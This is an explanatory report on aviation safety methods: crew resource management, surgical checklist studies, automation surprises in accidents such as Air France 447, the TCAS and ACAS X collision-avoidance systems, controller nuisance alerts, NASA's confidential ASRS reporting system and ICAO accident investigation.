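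In a cross-check, one pilot confirms what the other has done. If one enters a new altitude in the autopilot, the other reads it back from the display. The pilot who is not at the controls is called the pilot monitoring, a title that replaced "pilot not flying" at many airlines because it describes what that pilot does. The pilot monitoring watches the speed, altitude and flight path and calls out any deviation, a skill that automation can weaken.

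CRM courses also teach crew members to become more direct if a colleague does not respond. One method, by the former airline captain Robert Besco, has four steps called probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning. On United 173, the flight engineer could have asked how much fuel the captain wanted to land with, then told him that the tanks would soon be empty. He could then have said that they would crash unless they turned towards the airport, and finally that the captain must turn immediately. Many airlines tell first officers to take control if the captain ignores repeated challenges in a dangerous situation.

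Training pilots to monitor and challenge each other addresses a common failure. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major US airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part, and found poor monitoring or a failure to challenge an error in 31 of them. The captain had been flying in more than four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. Captains may take the controls more often in difficult conditions, but the figure is also consistent with first officers finding it harder to correct a captain than the reverse.

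### How far the evidence for CRM goes

Researchers usually assess training at several levels, from whether participants liked it to whether it changed results. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in 2001. Participants generally liked the courses, and most studies that looked for better attitudes or behaviour found them. The reviewers could not establish whether CRM had made flying safer. O'Connor and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a 2008 meta-analysis of 16 evaluations. They found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

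Observed behaviour is the most useful of these measures, because a pilot can praise teamwork on a questionnaire and still ignore a first officer. But crews in a simulator know someone is assessing them and may behave better than they would on an ordinary flight. Helmreich's group also found that attitudes worsened again over time, even with refresher courses, and that a small minority of pilots rejected the training.

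Evidence of how crew resource management (CRM) affects accidents comes mostly from individual cases. In 1989 an engine failure destroyed the hydraulic systems that powered a United DC-10's flight controls. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered with the remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, and Captain Al Haynes credited CRM. Nobody can say how many would have survived without it. The FAA has required CRM training at all major US airlines since 1998, so there is no comparable group of untrained crews, and fatal crashes are too rare for a modest effect to show up in the data.

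### The same methods in operating theatres

The effect of team training on deaths is easier to measure in surgery than in aviation, because deaths are much more common and hospitals adopted the training at different times. A nurse who sees a surgeon about to make a mistake also faces much the same difficulty as a first officer with a captain. Three large studies, in the United States, Canada and eight cities around the world, reached different results.

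| Study | What changed | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, World Health Organization (WHO) programme | Surgical checklist | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 74 US veterans' hospitals | Team training | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 34 other US veterans' hospitals | No training yet | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | Surgical checklist | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Haynes and colleagues published results for the WHO surgical checklist in 2009. The 19-item checklist requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves and discuss likely problems. Major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent after the checklist was introduced. The study compared each hospital before and after the change but had no control group, so other improvements could explain part of the drop.

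Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths fell by 18 percent at the veterans' hospitals that had received the training and by 7 percent at those that had not. The trained hospitals had started with a higher death rate and finished level with the rest, so some of their improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad period. But a return to normal less easily explains why death rates fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme.

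In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 operations. They found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. Their best estimate was a 9 percent fall in the odds of death, with a plausible range from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. That range excludes anything like the near-halving in the WHO study but includes a fall as large as the one at the trained veterans' hospitals.

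Implementation probably explains part of the difference. The veterans' hospitals prepared for two months and spent a day training surgical staff to hold briefings and challenge one another. Coaches followed up every quarter for a year. Ontario's hospitals had no common programme of team training. They had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and nearly all claimed to use it almost every time. But staff can tick every box without the surgeon present or anyone listening. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely reason for Ontario's result was that many teams had not really used the checklist.

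Other studies give this explanation some support. At a Dutch university hospital, van Klei and colleagues (2012) found much lower mortality when staff had completed the whole checklist, and no benefit when they had completed only part of it. But staff are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are already in greater danger. In a Norwegian trial, Haugen and colleagues (2015) avoided much of this problem by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in random order, after training the staff. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

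## Dividing control between pilots and automation

Crew resource management teaches pilots to check each other, but an autopilot flies all but a few minutes of most airline flights. The crew chooses its settings, watches it, and takes over if it stops or does something wrong. This usually works well, but it fails when pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing or suddenly have to do a task by hand that they seldom practise.

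Autopilots and automatic throttles have many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set speed, and some modes change without a command from the crew. Mode confusion occurs when pilots believe one mode is active but another is. It can lead to an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

### The hardest tasks with the least practice

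In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants but drew some examples from cockpits.

People are bad at monitoring automation. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is also difficult, because manual skills fade without use and someone who has not been controlling a process needs time to work out its state. Something has probably gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most training, because people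 rarely have to intervene.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was unrealistic. She also wanted automatic systems to make their failures obvious. She based her argument on earlier research and did not test it herself, but later studies of pilots tested parts of it.

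### What pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, describe a lack of mode awareness, in which pilots do not understand what the automation is doing or will do next. They had studied the problem in the early 1990s on the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route and descent.

A questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline drew 135 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had struggled with the system may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high. The incidents the pilots described are more informative. One crew's aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have started descending because they had not updated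 the cruising altitude after a controller changed it. Its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before they noticed.

Sarter and Woods then built such problems into a one-hour simulated flight and tested 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced on the 737-300. Most handled the routine tasks well. But when the instructor asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would otherwise have pushed the power back up. Seven did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller told them to turn away from traffic. Some might have done better in a real emergency than when answering questions, but a pilot avoiding a collision has no time to try several buttons.

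In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. Between 19 and 86 percent gave a complete and correct answer, depending on the event. The displays are part of the problem. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, a simulator study, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) found that poorly designed feedback made pilots slower to notice disturbances to their flight path, and the delay made the disturbances worse.

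### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting, and two first officers were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

Without reliable airspeed, the flight computers also switched to an alternate control law. Under the A330's normal law, they prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but the alternate law lacks this protection. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. If he had kept the pitch and thrust roughly as they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the tubes cleared about a minute later.

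A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds, but the pilot mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The captain returned almost as the warning stopped. The aircraft was still stalled, but its computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back. Pulling back could silence it again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

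This closely fits Bainbridge's argument. The pilots had to take over when their instruments were unreliable, at an altitude where airline crews rarely fly by hand. French investigators found that neither first officer had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. But lack of practice does not fully explain why the crew failed to act on a stall warning that lasted almost a minute. The investigators thought that guidance bars on the displays, which at times indicated that the nose should go up, may have convinced the pilot that he was doing the right thing.

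Asiana Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 after the pilot flying misunderstood what the automatic throttle would do. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected a mode that made it start to climb towards an altitude set earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a hold mode where it no longer controlled the speed. He still expected it to add power when needed. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

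The Air France pilots knew that they were flying by hand, but the Asiana pilot did not realise that he now had to control the speed himself, because the automatic throttle was still switched on. Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail in an obvious way applies better to Asiana, where nothing had broken and no alarm signalled the change.

### Which skills fade

In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

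Hand-flying skills can fade too. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported a simulator test of 126 airline pilots in which long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots. But the Air France 447 crew mainly needed to recognise what had failed and leave the pitch and thrust alone, which is closer to the skills that had faded in Casner's study. Flying by hand in good weather with every instrument working would give little practice at that.

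In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Its broader 2022 guidance treats managing the flight path as the crew's main task, with or without automation. It advises airlines to train pilots to monitor the automation, move between levels of it, and take over after a surprise. It also recommends flying by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, which carries its own risk because pilots are practising with passengers on board. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to remedies such as training and procedures, which can worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

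None of this means that airliners would be safer with less automation. Airbus has estimated that fatal loss-of-control accidents are about 75 percent less frequent on its generation of computer-controlled aircraft with stall protection than on the generation before. Airbus has an interest in the result, and newer aircraft differ in other ways too, so the protection may not account for the whole difference, but the difference is large. Crashes also give a biased picture of automation, because investigators study the flights on which it failed and seldom hear of those on which it prevented an accident.

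### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) reverses the usual division of work. Automation monitors for a rare danger, which people do badly, and the pilots follow its instructions. The United States has required the current version, TCAS II, on certain commercial aircraft since 1993, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026).

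About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the range, and the change in range gives the closing speed:

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed

TCAS divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate the time until they meet, which gives crews a similar warning at any speed. Two aircraft eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds. The estimate is less useful when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft a quarter of a nautical mile apart and closing at 60 knots have 15 seconds by this formula, yet they could collide much sooner if one of them turned. TCAS therefore also issues an alert if another aircraft comes within a minimum distance.

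TCAS issues a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. It announces "traffic, traffic", and pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre on the advisory alone. If the threat continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory at 15 to 35 seconds, instructing pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It does not instruct them to turn because it measures direction too imprecisely.

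When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. If both units pick the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one changes. This coordination protects the aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite of what its unit orders.

### Überlingen and the rule that followed

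On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late. He was working two positions while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
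|---|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew continues down | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. The Tupolev crew had discussed the contradiction between TCAS and the controller, and followed the controller. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the airline's manual gave priority to air traffic control, so the crew's choice was not simply indiscipline.

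A near miss in January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, had been a clear warning. The crew of one, a 747, followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb. The other aircraft was descending in response to its own TCAS command.

In November 2003 ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path.

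TCAS has better information than the controller for this one decision. It updates about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old, and the controller usually cannot see what TCAS has told the crews to do. It also coordinates the two aircraft, whereas a controller has to speak to one crew at a time. TCAS has priority for less than a minute, and only over vertical movement. Controllers have much better information for arranging traffic minutes ahead because they know where each aircraft is going.

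### Computing the advisories in advance

Engineers wrote the rules inside TCAS by hand and refined them over many years. For its successor, ACAS X, they had a computer work out the rules instead. They gave it a model of how two aircraft might move over the next few seconds and a cost for each bad outcome, very high for a near-collision and low for an unnecessary alert. The computer worked backwards from the closest approach and calculated, for every situation in the model:

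expected cost of an action = its cost now + the average cost of what may follow

The results go into a table, and each second the unit on the aircraft looks up the action with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an alert has a penalty of 1. If waiting another second adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a collision, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.1, and the system stays silent. If waiting adds 1 in 100, the expected penalty is 10, and the system issues an alert.

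This method can find better advisories than people would write, but people still have to choose the penalties. A higher penalty for alerts reduces nuisance alerts but raises the risk of collision. The table is too large for anyone to check entry by entry, so engineers test it on huge numbers of simulated encounters. The FAA has approved the standards for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. A helicopter version, ACAS Xr, was still in development in early 2026.

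### The Washington collision, with other equipment

On 29 January 2025 a PSA Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided 278 feet above the Potomac, near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system (TCAS). The jet's crew got a traffic advisory 19 seconds before impact but no instruction to climb, because TCAS II suppresses these instructions, called resolution advisories, below 900 feet in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. Wagner calls these limits a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts.

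The traffic advisory came too late to be of much use. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and manoeuvre. This left 6.5 seconds to find the helicopter, but city lights hid it until about 10 seconds before the collision.

For its final report, the NTSB (2026) had MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulate the encounter with different equipment. The laboratory ran each set-up at least 100 times with varying position errors. It counted a near-collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and assumed pilots obeyed every resolution advisory after five seconds.

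| Equipment | Lowest altitude for the jet's resolution advisories | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jet with ACAS Xa | 900 feet, as now | No resolution advisory; traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier |
| Jet with TCAS II | 300 feet | Over 65% less risk of a near-collision |
| Jet with ACAS Xa | 300 feet | Over 90% less risk |
| Jet with TCAS II, helicopter with draft ACAS Xr | 900 feet, as now | Over 50% less risk |

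A new system alone would therefore have gained the jet's crew only a few seconds. Most of the benefit came from allowing advisories at lower altitudes or equipping the helicopter. But the simulations covered a single encounter in which an advisory was needed, so they could not show how often a 300-foot limit would interrupt safe landings at busy airports, where aircraft routinely pass close to each other. A pilot that close to the ground also has little room to descend. Homendy explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the NTSB asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners, but to study the lower limits before requiring those.

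The NTSB also simulated ADS-B In, equipment that receives the GPS positions other aircraft broadcast. The jet's crew would have heard alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, each giving the helicopter's direction and distance. They might still not have seen it against the city lights, but they would have had time to question the controller or abandon the approach. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before impact, but their helmets could not play its sound, and other Army pilots said they were too busy when flying low to look down at a screen. A bill to expand the use of ADS-B In passed the Senate in December 2025 but failed in the House in February, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026).

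### Nuisance alerts in the control room

The controller also had an automatic warning. According to the NTSB, his conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. Such alerts were common in the Washington tower. One was audible in the background of 18 of his transmissions in the previous half hour.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 US facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of the alerts in en route centres, which handle cruising aircraft, or to 44 percent of those near airports. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert. An estimated 81 to 87 percent of the alerts were nuisance alerts, which met the system's criteria but gave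 controllers no useful information.

They feared that so many unnecessary alerts would make controllers slow to react to a real one. Anecdotal evidence supports this. After a collision at North Las Vegas that killed four people, the controller described the frequent alerts as "white noise", according to AOPA's *NTSB: Wrong-runway lineup probable cause of midair*. The controllers' federation IFATCA (2024) reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to switch off their safety systems completely.

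In the best direct test of whether false alerts affect how controllers respond to true ones, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 alerts, 45 percent of them false. Centres with more false alerts had more non-responses, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. However, the study covered en route centres, where controllers generally have more time than in a tower.

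The Washington controller also responded to his alert, after about six seconds, but he only asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. He should have warned both crews and told them how to avoid each other. His supervisor did not recall the alert. The alert looked and sounded the same for a minor conflict as for an imminent collision, so the controller had to judge the urgency himself while handling 12 aircraft. Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended alerts that become more prominent as the danger grows, and the NTSB made much the same recommendation 19 years later.

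## Collecting confidential reports of errors and near misses

Many near misses set off no alert, so a regulator learns of them only if someone involved reports them. In 1974 the FAA had no formal system for pilots and controllers to report unsafe procedures near airports. Some kept quiet because they feared punishment.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 was heading for Washington's Dulles airport in cloud and turbulence. When it was 44 nautical miles away, a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. He noticed the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby route, but decided it did not apply to him. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing everyone on board.

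The NTSB found that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier. They descended to 1,800 feet too soon, but landed safely and realised their mistake when they looked at the chart again. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the reporting system that grew out of the crash, identifies the airline as United. United had recently begun letting its pilots report incidents anonymously and without punishment. It warned its own crews and contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles, but made no recommendation to the FAA, and no system existed for telling other airlines.

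Better reporting might not have been enough. The US Air Force had questioned this kind of clearance in 1967, and in 1970 TWA itself told the FAA that the confusion could lead to disaster. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December, then cancelled the notice six months later. But if other airlines had known what happened to the United crew, they could have warned their pilots about Dulles without waiting for the FAA.

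### Why NASA runs the system

The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975 and offered to waive penalties for most people who reported. Reynard, who directed the programme's successor, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that many in aviation did not trust an agency that could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers wanted data on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with NASA running it and the FAA paying for it.

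NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists four design principles:

- **Voluntary:** nobody has to file a report. Reynard thought that compulsory systems might collect more reports but that volunteers gave fuller accounts.
- **Confidential:** NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter or others involved.
- **Non-punitive:** the FAA does not use the reports as evidence, and it waives penalties for many honest mistakes.
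- **Independent:** reports go to an agency with no authority over the people who file them. NASA also bars ASRS analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

ASRS's independence from the FAA probably mattered more than the waiver, because the FAA's own programme had offered a waiver too. ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

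### What happens to a report

A pilot can file a report on the ASRS website, by post, or through an airline that forwards a copy. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. Most analysts are current or retired pilots, or retired controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name still attached.

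The analysts classify all the remaining reports and combine those that describe the same event. They then choose some for full analysis and may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. Next they delete names, including those of companies, and send the part of the form that identifies the reporter back to that person. This slip shows the date NASA received the report, so the reporter can later prove that it arrived on time.

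An analyst then codes the report using standard categories so people can search for similar events. The codes cover what happened, what contributed to it and what kept it from becoming an accident. After a final check, the report enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

If a report reveals a hazard that needs prompt attention, NASA sends an alert, without names and before publication, to whoever can correct the problem, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. NASA cannot order a correction and does not investigate the report itself.

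### What the FAA promises

The legal protection has two parts. Under federal regulations, the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in enforcement action unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as a controller's account or a radar recording. In that case, under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

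- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

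People can file as many reports as they like, but the five-year condition limits how often they can avoid a penalty. If the FAA finds a violation, that finding counts against the person the next time, even if it waives the penalty. Controllers come under a separate programme.

### Two million reports and their results

NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one alert for every 280 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 when the system began. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that airlines forward about 107,100 of 126,000 reports a year, so most reports start in an airline's own reporting programme.

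NASA credits ASRS with a part in several major changes, including crew resource management, the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, the TCAS collision-avoidance system and the replacement of the title "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring". The claim about crew resource management is credible, although NASA's researchers also drew on sources other than confidential reports. The claim about TCAS is weaker because engineers had been working on collision avoidance since the 1950s, but ASRS reports may have strengthened the case for the system.

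The evidence for smaller changes is better, because NASA records the replies to its alerts. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for circling a navigation beacon, and said it would correct them. NASA chose these examples, so they do not show how often an alert leads to action. In the first three months of ASRS, however, the FAA and others replied to 108 of 130 alerts.

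Nobody knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Reynard thought it had saved lives but accepted that an accident that did not happen cannot be documented. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report, so preventing a single airliner crash would justify decades of processing.

### Other ways to find out

An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is a confidential reporting programme that an airline runs for its own employees under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. Representatives of all parties to the agreement review the reports together. The airline knows its own routes and procedures and can correct many problems directly. But employees may be less frank with their employer, and a company may be tempted to hide information that could embarrass it or help a competitor. The FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management*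 (January 2026) sets out how a corporation can run one programme for several of its companies.

In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines copy data from recorders on their aircraft and use software to find flights that exceeded set limits, such as a landing approach that was too fast. This does not depend on anyone filing a report. The data can show that an aircraft was 20 knots too fast at 500 feet, but not why. A pilot's report can explain that a controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up.

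The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) pools ASAP and FOQA data from many airlines with other information, such as radar tracks, so analysts can see whether a problem at one airline also occurs at others. Federal law limits the disclosure of ASAP and FOQA data (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). This makes airlines more willing to share, but outsiders cannot check the results as they can with the public ASRS database.

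The European Union relies more on mandatory reporting. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain others to report listed types of event within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. The regulation also requires voluntary reporting systems for other hazards, and it bars employers from punishing people who report honest mistakes.

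| Channel | What it reveals best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Why people made mistakes, across the whole industry | Events that nobody noticed or chose to report |
| ASAP | Problems within one airline | Problems elsewhere, and mistakes that staff hide from their employer |
| FOQA | How often recorded flights exceeded set limits | The crew's reasons, and hazards that the recorders do not measure |
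| ASIAS | Patterns across airlines and airports | Airlines that do not take part, and gaps in the original data |
| EU mandatory reports | Serious events of the listed types | Hazards not on the list, and mistakes known only to the person who made them |

A legal duty to report works best when someone else is likely to know about the event. A pilot gains little by staying silent about an engine failure, because the airline's maintenance records will show it. But if a pilot misreads a chart and corrects the mistake before anyone notices, no authority can tell that a report is missing. Pilots are more likely to report such a mistake through a voluntary system that strongly protects those who report, so a country needs both mandatory and voluntary reporting.

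### Why report counts do not measure danger

The number of reports depends on people's behaviour as well as on the number of events:

reports = events × share of events reported × reports per reported event

The number of reports can rise even when the events they describe become less common. Suppose that pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in a year, people report 20 percent of these events, and each reported event produces an average of 1.4 reports, for a total of 280. The next year there are only 800 events, but people report 30 percent of them. The total rises to 336 reports, a 20 percent increase, although there were 20 percent fewer events.

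Nobody knows what share of errors and near misses is reported. NASA warns users of its data that the several thousand altitude deviations reported to it each year might be over half of all that occur or only a small fraction.

People can interpret changes in the number of reports in opposite ways. NASA called a surge in ASRS reports in 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described a fall in reports to its programme as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, though the foundation planned to check for "reporting fatigue". AIN (2025) thought lower participation might be the likelier explanation for a drop that year, since ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. Any of these interpretations could be right,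 and the counts alone are not enough to determine which.

Comparing types of event within the same programme has the same problem. The foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) treats trends in its two largest categories, altitude deviations and close encounters with other aircraft, as reliable because the foundation receives hundreds of such reports a year. A large sample reduces random variation but not bias. For example, controllers often notice when an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude, so pilots have an extra reason to report it and claim protection.

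NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service tried to measure how often safety events occur by asking pilots how many of each type they had experienced (National Academies, *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service*, 2009). *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that reviewers concluded the data should not be used to measure rates or trends. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) is a better source for the events it can detect, because it covers flights whether or not the crew reports anything.

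Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, considered counting incidents largely a waste of time, according to *Incident reporting and patient safety*. Reports are much better for revealing hazards than for counting incidents, and one good account can be enough to reveal a hazard. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington before the 2025 collision.

### How far to trust the reports

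Some events produce several reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation received 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in 2025. Multiple reports inflate the count of events if nobody matches them, but they also help analysts understand what happened, because a captain and a first officer may have noticed different things.

Participation is uneven too. Of the 8,846 reports ASRS received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 53 percent and mechanics only 3 percent. Maintenance faults surely matter more than that share suggests. NASA has a separate form for mechanics, but filing it is voluntary, so inspections and mandatory defect reports have to fill much of the gap.

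People may also describe events in ways that make them look less guilty, as the FAA acknowledges. ASRS reduces this temptation because the waiver depends on what the person did and when they filed, not on how convincing the report is. Reynard found that people admitted to human error in more than 70 percent of reports, which is some evidence of candour, though it cannot show what they left out.

Even an honest account can be wrong. Experienced pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders later show. ASRS analysts may question the reporter but may not ask anyone else to confirm the story, so a report is a reason to investigate, not proof. In a 2023 alert, for example, ASRS questioned procedures for moving aircraft around the terminals at Charlotte. The airport investigated and found that a controller had given one crew the wrong instructions.

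The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 in response to the objection that immunity lets people break rules without consequence. Reynard thought that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme. The present version does not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, but it still lets some careless pilots avoid suspension. That seems acceptable, since the FAA would never have heard of many of these mistakes without the reports.

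The waiver is less clearly necessary. Reynard believed that a system might succeed without it, but not without the promise to keep reports out of enforcement cases. If he was right, the FAA could punish more of the violations it discovers by other means and still receive reports. But nobody has tested this in the United States, and a failed experiment could destroy trust that NASA has built over 50 years.

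## Investigating accidents and deciding whom to punish

NASA's promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents. After a crash, investigators need pilots, controllers and mechanics to be just as frank, even though they may face trial.

### From the wreckage to the final report

ICAO's Annex 13 sets out how countries investigate accidents. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation but can hand the work to another country. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, can each appoint a representative with technical advisers. A country whose citizens died can send an expert, who has fewer rights than a representative. After Air India Flight 171 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, India led the investigation. The United States took part because the aircraft was a Boeing 787, and British investigators joined because 53 passengers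 were British.

The lead investigator controls the wreckage and arranges for a laboratory, abroad if necessary, to read the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. Police or judges may run their own inquiry, but Annex 13 requires countries to keep it separate from the safety investigation. Within 30 days the investigators send out a preliminary report, which normally gives facts without conclusions.

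Investigators then test parts, compare the recorder data with other evidence and check rival explanations, sometimes in a simulator. The draft final report lists causes and contributing factors. The other countries involved have 60 days to comment, and the lead country must either amend the draft or, if a country asks, attach its comments. The NTSB published its comments on the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report because the Ethiopian investigators had not attached their latest version.

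Investigators should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If it is late, they must issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. They can recommend safety measures at any stage, and a country that receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days, but it does not have to agree.

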